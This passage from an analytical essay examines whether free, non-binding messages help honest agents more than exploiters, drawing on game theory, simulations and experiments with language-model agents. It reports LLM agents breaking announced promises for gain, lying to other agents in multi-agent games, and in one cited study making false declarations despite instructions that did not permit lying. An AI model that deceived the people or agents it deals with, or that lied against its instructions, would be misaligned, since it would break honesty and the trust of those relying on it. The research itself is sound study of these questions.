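In the prisoner's dilemma, people announced cooperation almost as readily as in the stag hunt, but only about one in ten of those who did kept their word. The messages didn't fool listeners, who cooperated about as rarely as the senders. But the payoffs discouraged cooperation more than those in the donation game. Mutual cooperation brought each player 20 points more than mutual defection, while defecting gained 30 against a cooperator and 60 against a defector. In the donation game, mutual help is worth 2 to each player and refusing to help gains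 1, so people might cooperate more often there.

Other experiments on the stag hunt found weaker effects. Charness describes one by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages at the same time. After both announced "stag", players hunted it only half the time in a game with Aumann's motive to mislead, but 96% of the time in a comparison game without it. The announcement was therefore much better evidence of what a player would do when players had nothing to gain from lying.

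When Charness repeated the game in which players had a motive to mislead, but let only one player send a message, both hunted stag in 84% of pairs. He could not say definitively why his results were so much better. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, people may lie less readily on paper than through a computer, and students in Barcelona may have expected more honesty from one another.

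Talk can also increase cooperation in social dilemmas, where theory predicts no effect. Song, Shen and Han (2025) review the experiments in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* and report that non-binding communication raises cooperation among people. The effect tends to fade when players are anonymous and meet only once, and to persist when the same people play repeatedly. They cite meta-analyses by David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet in 2010 as confirming this pattern across different kinds of communication.

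One explanation is that the experimenter's payoff table leaves out something the players care about. Farrell and Rabin note that people in prisoner's dilemmas with moderate stakes often act as if mutual cooperation gave them an extra reward. In the donation game, if each player got extra satisfaction worth more than 1 when both helped, helping would be the best reply to helping. The players would then be in a stag hunt, in which promises can be self-committing. On this reading, the human experiments fit the theory of cheap talk and show that people's interests overlap more than their earnings do.

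It is doubtful that this carries over to software. An AI agent may have a trained disposition that works like such a reward, but an exploiter by definition lacks that disposition. The form of the message may matter too. Charness proposes ranking cheap talk by how personal it is, from anonymous computer signals through written notes to face-to-face conversation, and suggests that dilemmas with more conflict may need the more personal kinds. Text that one program sends to another would rank among the least personal.

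### Simulated populations

Unlike human players, agents in evolutionary simulations start without scruples, and the more successful strategies spread. Salahshour (2019), in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, simulated agents that could choose among many signals, each with a fixed cost and no set meaning. Agents met at random and decided whether to cooperate after seeing both signals.

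In the prisoner's dilemma, signals rose and fell much as tags do in Traulsen and Nowak's model. When few agents used a signal, others lost little by cooperating with its users, so rules for cooperating with them could spread by chance until exploiters began using the signal. In most meetings, one agent cooperated and the other defected. Salahshour calls this a partial solution to the dilemma because agents do better than if everyone defected.

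In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, which found far more cooperation in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, Salahshour and two colleagues also varied how far the agents' interests overlapped by letting chance decide which of the two games each pair played. Cooperation was nearly complete when most meetings were stag hunts, and it declined gradually as prisoner's dilemmas became more common. In the stag hunt, most agents settled on a few signals that reduced their payoffs only slightly, while in the prisoner's dilemma agents kept moving to new signals as exploiters made the old ones unreliable.

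But their stag hunt is much easier than Aumann's. Hunting stag brings 5 with a willing partner and 0 without one, while hunting rabbits brings 3 or 1 in the same two cases. An agent does better hunting stag if more than a third of its partners do, which would be true even if they chose at random. Evolution might have produced widespread cooperation in such a game with little help from signals.

In a simplified mathematical version of the model that tracks only how common each signal is and how often agents cooperate with it, defecting always has the higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation dies out. To reproduce the partial cooperation seen in the simulations, the researchers had to add a bonus for cooperating with rare signals, which represents the short period before exploiters discover a new signal. They chose the size of the bonus to suit each game, and the prisoner's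 dilemma needed a far larger one than the stag hunt.

Results are similar for coordination in larger groups. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) simulated groups that sometimes faced a task needing a minimum number of contributors. Members that contributed nothing could still share the benefit. Signals for "we need to act" evolved under a wide range of conditions, typically when sending one reduced a member's payoff by less than half as much as contributing did.

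Both such signals and cooperation became more common as the task required more of the group to take part. This makes sense because members' interests overlap more when more of them are needed. When five of nine members are enough, a sixth can stay out and still share the benefit, although the benefit is smaller without its contribution. When all nine are needed, any member that stays out eliminates the benefit for everyone, including itself.

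### Talking to neighbours

In the 2025 model by Song and colleagues, agents can announce cooperation for free before a donation game. Sincere agents always announce and always help. Silent defectors do neither. Conditional cooperators announce and help only those that also announce. False signallers announce but never help. Conditional cooperators and false signallers lose a small amount of payoff because their strategies take more thought.

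When any agent can meet any other, cooperation fails unless success has little influence on which strategies spread. False signallers take over if the extra thought doesn't lower payoffs, and silent defectors generally take over if it does. The outcome changes when agents sit on a grid, play only with their four nearest neighbours and copy successful neighbours. Cooperators then form clusters and mostly meet one another. Biologists call this network reciprocity, and it can protect cooperation even without messages.

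Messages create a cycle that lets cooperators recover ground they would otherwise have lost for good. Conditional cooperators invade areas of silent defectors because they help each other and refuse to help anyone silent. Sincere agents then replace the conditional cooperators, since they get the same help without the extra thought. Silent defectors invade the sincere agents, and the cycle starts again.

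Messages are free in this model, but lying takes thought, which lowers the liar's payoff. False signallers can exploit conditional cooperators, but silent defectors, who need less thought, keep them in check. If thinking doesn't lower payoffs, false signallers dominate except where the temptation to defect is very weak. Part of the success of "cheap talk" here thus comes from a penalty that applies to liars but not to sincere agents, as the third position would predict.

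The four strategies were chosen from eight possible ones. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) included all eight in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* and found that cooperation on the grid survived under a wider range of conditions. One of the added strategies never announces anything and helps only agents that also stay silent. It replaces sincere agents and then loses ground to silent defectors, and this sequence keeps a longer cycle going. In a population without neighbourhoods, defectors still dominated.

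False signallers were weaker competitors than in the smaller model, but they could still do damage. In a fairly strong dilemma, cooperation was low when the extra thought reduced an agent's payoff by a tenth of the gain from mutual cooperation, because false signallers flourished. Cooperation was higher both when the reduction was much smaller and when it was nearly twice as large. So a slight change in how demanding deception is can raise or lower cooperation, and a developer would have trouble predicting which.

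These studies measure the strength of a dilemma by *r* = *c*/(*b* − *c*), where *b* is now the value of help to the recipient. With all eight strategies, cooperation stayed high until *r* reached about 0.3, so the recipient had to gain at least 4.3 times what the helper gave up. With four strategies, the limit was about 0.15, or 7.7 times. The donation game used so far has an *r* of 0.5, because the recipient gains only three times what the helper gives up. Even on a grid, talk would probably not bring widespread cooperation in that game.

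*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on a grid cooperated most when they adopted a strategy at random about once in every thousand updates, because these random choices broke up settled areas of defection. Random choices barely increased cooperation in populations where any agent could meet any other. AI agents that deal repeatedly with a few partners may resemble the agents on the grid, but those that meet strangers on an open market will not.

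### When overlap puts cooperators ahead

The difference between the two games is clearest when exploiters and honest agents gain the same ability to convince others. Suppose the agents in Aumann's stag hunt cannot communicate, and they all hunt rabbits and earn 7 each. Then all of them learn to announce "I will hunt stag" convincingly. Honest agents keep their word and believe others, while liars, a share *m* of the population, always hunt rabbits. Honest agents then average 9(1 − *m*), and liars average 8 − *m*.

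| Share of liars | Honest agents gain | Liars gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | −0.7 | 0.7 |

When fewer than one in eight agents lie, better signalling helps cooperative agents more than exploitative ones, even though messages are free and nobody can detect a lie. Liars can then get a higher payoff by becoming honest, so honesty spreads. Above that share, liars get the higher payoff, so lying spreads until messages are no longer worth listening to and everyone returns to hunting rabbits. In the donation game, the same change leaves mimics with a payoff 1 higher than that of honest agents, however few mimics there are.

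Free messages can therefore favour cooperators without any penalty for lying, but only where a successful lie earns less than mutual cooperation and liars are rare at the start. The people who deploy AI agents have some control over the payoffs and could, for instance, reward two agents for a joint result instead of each for its own share. In Crawford and Sobel's example, reducing the sender's bias from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the receiver's typical error from 0.18 to 0.13, a reduction that greater fluency could not achieve.

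## Do AI agents discount what they are told?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that agents can ignore a bad channel, but this protects cooperators only if they do ignore it. In the donation game, they would have to ignore the channel once fewer than a third of the senders are honest.

The listeners in Jaques and colleagues' experiment learned over long training which messages were worth responding to. An agent built on a language model usually gets no such training for a particular encounter, so it has to judge messages from its general training, its instructions and perhaps a few earlier meetings. Even if it recognises that another agent is lying, it may keep helping that agent.

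### Announcements in six games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and announce. The agents then made non-binding public announcements one after another and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. They rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings appeared in their instructions for the next round.

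The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The experiment had 126 conditions, each repeated 20 times. All five agents used the same model in 18 conditions, and the groups mixed two models in the other 108. The table shows how often agents in the single-model groups acted differently from what they had announced.

| Game | What makes it hard | GPT | Claude | Llama |
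|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | The group splits the bill, so an expensive meal is partly at others' expense | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the agents go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Everyone gets nothing if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One agent has to volunteer, and each prefers that another does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
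| Public Goods | Contributions benefit the group more than the contributor | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The extremes are 0% for Claude in Weakest Link and 98.6% for Llama in El Farol. No single model covered that whole range in Shi and colleagues' results, although they describe it as the range of one model. Still, each model was fairly reliable in some games and very unreliable in others, so a partner can't learn much about an agent's honesty from knowing which model it uses.

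Weakest Link is close to a stag hunt. Each agent earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own, so an agent that expects full effort from the others does best by making full effort itself. Claude agents always did what they announced and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. GPT agents averaged 0.62 and Llama agents 2.44. All three models had the same reason to be truthful, so overlapping interests allowed reliable communication but did not guarantee it.

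Agents can also become honest without becoming cooperative. In Public Goods, an agent earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.50 if everybody contributes fully. GPT and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. By then, Claude agents were earning 6.07 on average, so they were contributing something. GPT agents, who were earning 5.03, had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute little or nothing.

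### Broken announcements that exploit nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 to the diner who orders it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap meal is worth 5 and adds 2. A diner that switches from cheap to expensive gets a meal worth 5 more and pays 1.2 more, so it gains 3.8 whatever the others order. Each of the other four loses 1.2. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders cheap meals and 2 if everyone orders expensive ones.

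GPT and Llama agents both did the opposite of what they announced almost every time in this game. GPT agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. Since all five did this, each earned exactly 2 in every round and nobody gained from lying. Llama agents announced the expensive meal but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99. Counting broken announcements would therefore make a cooperative group look as exploitative as a selfish one.

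In both groups, the private plans had already described nearly all of the broken announcements. Shi and colleagues warn that a plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The Llama agents are a good reason to take this warning seriously, because an agent has no obvious motive to plan a selfish announcement and a generous act.

### When different models meet

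The mixed groups are a closer test of whether some agents exploit others. The table shows average earnings in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent used a different model from the other four.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent announces first: its earnings / theirs | Single agent announces last: its earnings / theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 2.37 | 0.23 / 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / 2.62 | −0.10 / 2.67 |
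| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 2.60 | 6.31 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 1.95 | 5.54 / 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

A Llama agent thus earned 1.55 to 2.77 less than the GPT or Claude agents around it. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds, although the Llama agent could see everyone's past announcements, orders and earnings. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

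Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama agents act as if an announcement were a commitment, while GPT and Claude agents treat it as non-binding. When the others promise to order cheap meals, a Llama agent orders one itself and then helps pay for the expensive meals they order instead.

This explanation fits the GPT groups better than the Claude groups. All five diners split the bill equally, so their earnings differ only because of what they eat, and we can work out their orders from their earnings. When the single Llama agent announced first, the four GPT or Claude agents ordered the expensive meal almost every time. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they must usually have announced truthfully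 that they would order the expensive meal. Yet the Llama agent lost more to the Claude agents, because it ordered the cheap meal about half the time with them and only about 31% of the time with the GPT agents.

The Llama agents' trust ratings don't suggest much credulity either. They rated GPT agents between 1.2 and 1.8 on average, on a scale where 1 means the other agent will definitely defect or lie. Their orders did match the announcements somewhat more often than by chance. A Llama agent that announced first ordered what a GPT agent had announced 52% of the time, compared with the 39% or so expected if it had ordered the same mix of meals regardless of the announcement.

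Believing the other diners' promises could not alone have caused the losses, because the expensive meal earns a diner 3.8 more even if all the others keep their promises. The Llama agent must also have been somewhat willing to cooperate, and it remained so after ten rounds of bad experience. An agent like this needs to become less generous towards partners it already distrusts, which better lie detection would not achieve.

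In one contrary result, two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more. This is hard to explain if Llama is simply the credulous model.

A gap in earnings can also arise without exploitation. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in El Farol as small, but their detailed results include one of 8.51, between a Claude agent that announced last and four Llama agents. An agent gets 10 for going to an uncrowded bar and 0 for staying at home. The Llama agents averaged 0.04, so they almost always stayed at home. The Claude agent took nothing from them by going.

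In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT agents that lied usually earned more than the Llama agents they lied to. It is unclear how much lying contributed to this gap, because agents made announcements in every condition. A Llama agent that was equally willing to order cheap meals would have earned less than the GPT agents even without announcements.

### Who a lie harms

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, sorts broken promises by their effects. It used the same six games, each played only once. Each model was told what it and the other players had announced, then chose an action. The nine models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average.

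The researchers sorted these departures by whether the agent gained and whether the group lost, assuming that the other players kept their word:

| | Group does not lose | Group loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains | Win-win | Selfish |
| Agent does not gain | Altruistic, if the group gains | Sabotaging |

Suppose one volunteer is enough and two agents have announced that they will volunteer. If only one of them drops out, that agent gains and the rest are as well off as before, so the broken promise is win-win. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that promises to order the cheap meal and then orders the expensive one gains at the group's expense.

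The game determines which kinds of departure from a promise are possible. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable departure harms the group. El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma allow no selfish departures in this sense, only win-win and sabotaging ones. In the games with two possible actions, models took individually profitable departures more than 70% of the time. Most broken promises benefited the model that broke them, but models differed a good deal in how often these promises also harmed the group when broken.

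The 56.6% figure is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks, because the models did not choose the promises they broke. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, which in a two-action game assigns each action to the model equally often. A model that ignored the announcements and always ordered the expensive meal would count as lying half the time. In most cases, the models broke a promise without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, which suggests that something like this was common.

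The study assigned the promises to give every model the same opportunities to break them. But the other players existed only as descriptions, so nobody heard a promise and relied on it. The study therefore shows how willing models are to break a promise, but it can't show whether liars or honest agents gain more from being able to make one.

### After a betrayal

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) gave agents a liar that was easier to discount because it told the same lie in every round. Four agents played five rounds of a stag hunt, and in each round they broadcast one word and then chose an action. An agent that hunted hare always got 3, while an agent that hunted stag got 10 if all four did so and 0 otherwise. Hunting stag is therefore better on average only if the chance that all three partners will also hunt stag is above 30%.

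In some groups, the researchers replaced one agent with a simple program that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. The other agents used Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3, and later repetitions added GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After the first round, the agents could see that one player had said "stag" and hunted hare. If they expected it to do so again, their best reply was to hunt hare.

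The real agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last. These averages combine models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in all 19 of its trials and Mixtral in all 13, but Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13.

The models that switched to hare averaged 2.42 per round, almost exactly what an agent earns by hunting stag once and hare four times. Those that mostly kept hunting stag averaged 0.45. In one fifth-round explanation, Qwen wrote that a player had consistently hunted hare but that the group's repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust, and it hunted stag again.

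A model's scepticism could vary with group size, however. In groups of four, GPT-4o always ended up defecting, sometimes in the first round, before anybody had lied to it. In groups of five and six, it permanently switched to defecting in fewer than half of its trials. El Mir and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between models came from training, model size or something else.

The liar averaged 3 per round and the real agents 1.5, but lying did not raise the liar's score, because an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever it says and whatever the others do. The liar harmed its partners without taking anything from them, so it was more a saboteur than an exploiter. In Aumann's stag hunt, by contrast, a liar gains 1 if it is believed.

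We can estimate how much the real agents gained from messages. In an earlier study of the game by Madmoun and Lahlou, which El Mir and colleagues build on, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%, so we assume that agents without messages would all hunt hare and earn 3 per round. The real agents averaged 8 in groups without a liar, so messages brought them 5 more per round there, but 1.5 less in groups with a liar. On average they gained from messages unless more than about 77% of groups contained a liar. If agents met at random, nearly four in ten would have to be liars to reach that share. The liar gained nothing from messages in any group.

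Communication therefore favoured honest agents under a wide range of conditions in this game, even though many of them responded badly to lies. The main reason was that successful cooperation was worth more than three times as much as hunting alone, and lying earned nothing extra.

El Mir and colleagues also tried a less predictable liar, which hunted hare only half the time. Its average payoff was 2.64, and its partners' was 2.37. El Mir and colleagues call this an 11% premium for the liar, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 or 0.8, so the difference could easily be chance. Both payoffs are below the 3 that every agent could have secured by hunting hare.

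### When the prompt raises the suspicion

A small change in the instructions could make the same models distrust honest partners. In another part of the experiment, each agent saw messages from only two of its three partners, and no agent was programmed to lie. When the instructions explained this restriction, all four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the instructions didn't mention it, they did so in every round.

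El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents that knew about the restriction began to worry about what the hidden player intended. But the instructions encouraged that worry by telling agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The version that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players, so the two versions differed in more than one way.

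Even so, the result shows that an agent can be too sceptical as well as too trusting. The agents that knew about the restriction earned 2.4 on average, while the others earned 10. A developer's general warning to distrust other agents might reduce an agent's earnings more than occasional lies would, depending on how many liars it meets.

### Steadier play between similar agents

Messages can have large benefits when nobody has set out to lie. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games in which both agents used the same small model (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B or Gemma 2 9B). The four types of game included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and they presented each in six settings, such as business or international relations. In half the games, the agents exchanged one sentence before each round.

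Agents changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% of the time without them. With messages, agents became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average earnings rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

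It is less clear that the agents were learning anything from one another. Without messages, Qwen agents changed their action after every round in about nine out of ten games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that switch together between cooperating and defecting each average 2 per round, while two that always cooperate each earn 3. Anything that stopped the agents from switching and left them cooperating would therefore have raised their earnings.

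The researchers tested this by replaying past games with different text in place of the partner's message and calculating how likely the model was to change its action between rounds. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by about 13 percentage points, but so did the agent's *own* message when the researchers presented it as the partner's. Unrelated text lowered it by 7 points. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered it about as much as the real message did.

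There was some sign of discounting too. The effect of a friendly or self-interested message depended on whether the partner had just cooperated, so the models took conduct into account when responding to messages. Lorè and colleagues did not compare honest agents with liars, so their results show that both members of a pair can benefit from talking, but not who would gain more if one of them lied.

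### Cooperative and selfish partners

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) did pair agents with different dispositions. Each agent's instructions described it as cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew how the other was described. Each pair used one of four models: GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. Agents exchanged ordinary English, sequences of ten numbers with no agreed meaning, or nothing. In another condition, a program supplied random numbers.

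The effects differed too much between models to support a general rule. In a single prisoner's dilemma between selfish agents, English messages increased cooperation for GPT-4o. For Claude Haiku, the cooperation rate was 2% with English messages and 53% with decimal numbers that the agents chose themselves. Across the study, meaningful messages tended to lower cooperation when at least one agent was selfish.

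A lower cooperation rate can mean that a cooperative agent has stopped letting its partner exploit it. With Mistral Large, cooperative agents nearly always cooperated and selfish ones almost never did, so a mixed pair usually had a cooperation rate of 50%. In a single stag hunt with English messages, the rate fell to 27%. If the selfish agent still never cooperated, the cooperative agent must have cooperated about 54% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

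In that game, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 while its partner gets 3, and two agents that defect get 2 each. On this reading, English messages raised the cooperative agent's average payoff from 0 to about 0.9 and lowered the selfish agent's from 3 to about 2.5. This would be useful discounting, since communication helped the cooperator at the exploiter's expense. It is only an inference, because Buscemi and colleagues report cooperation averaged over both agents. For most of their other results, one cannot tell from that average which agent gained.

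In single games, agents sensibly ignored the values of numbers that the program had generated at random, while numbers chosen by another agent measurably affected their choices. But the presence of random numbers could still reduce cooperation. Two cooperative Mistral agents playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated only about 60% of the time with random numbers, compared with at least 85% in the other conditions.

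### Declared attacks and remembered lies

A liar has more to lose if receivers can compare its past declarations with its actions. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave some agents this information in a longer game. Agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours, and could announce whom they planned to attack next. They also drew on a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the decline.

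These declarations reduced the risk of extinction but did not stop the fighting. Some agents made false declarations even when their instructions did not permit lying. Explicit permission to lie led mainly to more bluffing and diversion, not to more direct betrayals.

Depletion was slower when agents had records of whether their neighbours had kept to their declarations, together with information about the state of the biosphere. This gives some support to the idea that memory makes communication more useful. But Bhandary and colleagues link a fall in the rate of lying to the information about the biosphere, not to the records, so it would be premature to conclude that reputation made these agents more honest. A lower risk of extinction also benefits all the players, so it doesn't show whether honest players gained more than liars.

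### How far the results carry over

Many of the models in these experiments were already old when researchers tested them, and developers have since released newer ones. A newer model might recognise a liar more quickly, but it might also lie more convincingly, and the dispute is about how these two abilities balance. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model or for GPT-4o are weak evidence of how they balance in current models.

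The instructions may matter as much as the models. El Mir and colleagues told each agent that its "sole objective" was to maximise its personal score. *When Agents Lie* told agents to maximise their outcome, and its request for a private plan asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. Agents that follow such instructions have a reason to break promises, and the request for a plan prompts them to think about doing so. An operator that wanted its agent to be a reliable trading partner would probably write different instructions.

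The games also leave out many ways a receiver could protect itself. A diner in *When Agents Lie* could not leave the table, choose other companions or ask about a suspicious announcement. In the stag hunt, each agent could say only one word at a time. Real agents may face none of these limits, but being able to say more would also give a liar more ways to explain away its last betrayal.

An experiment to directly measure whether better signalling helps honest agents more than exploiters would need known proportions of each, a way to improve every agent's signalling, and separate records of the two groups' earnings before and after the improvement. It would also need a game in which a liar gains by being believed, as in the donation game but not in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt.

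## Can AI agents have signals that exploiters cannot copy?

A receiver that is bad at spotting lies can still protect itself if honest partners have a signal that exploiters can't send. The yeast protein is one example, since it provides both the mark and the help. The third disagreement is over whether AI agents can have a similar signal.

Pessimists point out that an exploiter can write any sentence a cooperator can. It wouldn't help to make agents solve a puzzle that takes a dollar's worth of computing before anyone will deal with them, because the puzzle would cost exploiters and cooperators the same amount. Animal signals can stay honest when they are harder or riskier for dishonest animals to send than for honest ones, but that difference is missing here.

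Optimists reply that software can do things that animals can't. An agent can let a partner read its code or a log of its past dealings, and it can deposit money with a third party who will keep it if the agent cheats.

### How well receivers must tell agents apart

None of these methods has to work perfectly. Suppose nearly all agents in the donation game are honest, and each decides separately whether to help its partner. They refuse a share *d* of the mimics they meet and wrongly refuse a share *e* of honest partners. A rare mimic then averages 3(1 − *d*). An honest agent receives 3 from the partners that accept it and gives up 1 for each partner it accepts, so it averages 2(1 − *e*). Mimics stay out if

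3(1 − *d*) < 2(1 − *e*).

If honest agents wrongly refuse 10% of honest partners, they have to refuse more than 40% of mimics. They can refuse fewer mimics when cooperation is more valuable. If help is worth ten times what the helper gives up, refusing more than 19% is enough.

A general rise in signalling skill can change this balance. In the earlier example, mimics went from passing as cooperators in 50% of meetings to 70%, and honest agents were assumed to always recognise one another. The table adds some cases where honest agents wrongly refuse each other, which more convincing messages make less common.

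| | Honest partners refused | Mimics refused | Honest agents earn | Mimics earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| After | 2% | 30% | 1.96 | 2.1 |

Honest agents now gain too, but only 0.16 compared with the mimics' 0.6, so mimics still enter. Receivers could become stricter, but if they went back to refusing 10% of honest partners, they would again have to exclude more than 40% of mimics. That may no longer be possible once the two kinds of message have become more alike.

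### Facts that an agent can prove

An index is a signal that nobody can fake. The closest thing an AI agent has to one is a fact about itself that others can verify. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that such facts tend to become known even if nobody has to reveal them.

Suppose four agents have audited logs showing that they kept 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their agreements, and partners offer better terms to agents they expect to be more reliable. If no agent shows its log, partners assume each kept the average, 60%. The 90% agent can get better terms by showing its log. The average among the remaining agents then falls to 50%, so the 70% agent shows its log too, and then the 50% agent does the same. Only the 30% agent stays silent, and partners can infer from this that it is the least reliable. Economists call this process unravelling. It strongly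 favours cooperators, because an exploiter can't forge a good log or conceal a bad record by staying silent.

However, unravelling can fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the known reasons, which include the resources needed to prove something and uncertainty about whether an agent can prove it.

The uncertainty could matter a great deal while few agents have audited logs. Suppose half of all agents are cooperators, and a fraction *v* of these can prove it. The silent agents are then the exploiters and the cooperators without proof. Receivers still break even by engaging when a third of their partners are cooperators. While *v* is below one half, more than a third of the silent agents are cooperators, so receivers do best to engage with them, and exploiters keep getting help. Once *v* passes one half, receivers refuse all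 silent agents, including the cooperators without proof.

A log is also evidence only about the program that produced it. An operator can build a good record with an honest agent and then run a different one under the same name.

Disclosure can fail even when it is free and everyone knows it is possible, because the receiver may use what it learns against the sender. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One is secretly strong and would like to prove it, because its rival would then offer a better split and both would avoid war. But inspectors assessing its army would also learn the location of its weak point, which the rival could attack. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and the two go to war.

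Bargaining has the same problem in a milder form. An agent that proves it can do a job for 40 may get an offer of 40. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, where a principal who learned an agent's private information would offer terms that are no better for the agent than turning the deal down. In some stable outcomes, the agent does worse than if it had been unable to prove anything. Cooperators may therefore have good reasons to withhold facts, which makes it easier for exploiters to stay silent without being identified.

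### Labelling trustworthy bots

Honest agents may also fail to benefit from being different if receivers don't know what the difference means. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 675 people in total. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Points given away tripled, and the chosen candidate returned as many of the 30 as it had decided to. Before choosing, selectors could send each candidate a question and read the answers.

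In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and the participants didn't know this. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. Selectors could in principle have told them apart easily, since the bots' messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. But they chose bots slightly less than half the time. They had no measurable prejudice against bots and expected about 14 points from either kind of candidate. By the last round, they were overestimating the human candidates by 4 points because they were giving them credit for the bots' generosity.

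In the second experiment, some groups saw a label showing whether each candidate was a person or a bot. The label hurt the bots at first. Selectors who invested chose a human 59% of the time in the first two of the ten rounds, but chose a bot 58% of the time in the last five. In groups without labels, selectors never developed a preference.

This is fairly direct evidence that a reliable label can turn trustworthiness into an advantage. But the label showed only that a partner was a bot, not that it was trustworthy. Selectors learned over several rounds that bots returned more, which was true only because the researchers had used one generous model for all of them. If exploiters had also been running bots, those bots would have carried the same label.

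### Reading a partner's code

Some theorists have looked for a signal that shows what an agent will do in the present encounter, not just what it is or what it did before. An unbreakable promise to help isn't enough, because the partner still does better by not helping in return. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if it depends on what the partner does.

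Programs can make conditional commitments by reading each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that sees the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that helps if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. An exploiter can copy this code, but the copy will then help its partner because the code is both the signal and the source of the behaviour, as with the protein in yeast.

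The weakness of this program is that it refuses nearly everyone. If two honest developers' programs differ by one character, the programs refuse each other. In the recognition condition, *d* is 1, but *e* may also be close to 1.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it helps unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates its partner playing against it and copies what the partner does. The partner may also run a simulation, but the chain ends when one of the simulated programs helps unconditionally, and the programs above it then copy that help. Two such programs always help each other, even if different developers wrote them. A program that always refuses gets help only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.15.

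A cleverer exploiter would help in simulations and refuse in the real encounter. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore prevent their programs from detecting how deep in a chain of simulations they are. Their main contribution is to let programs also disclose private information conditionally. In the war example, the strong country's program would admit inspectors only if the rival's program would accept an agreed split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such programs can reach any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

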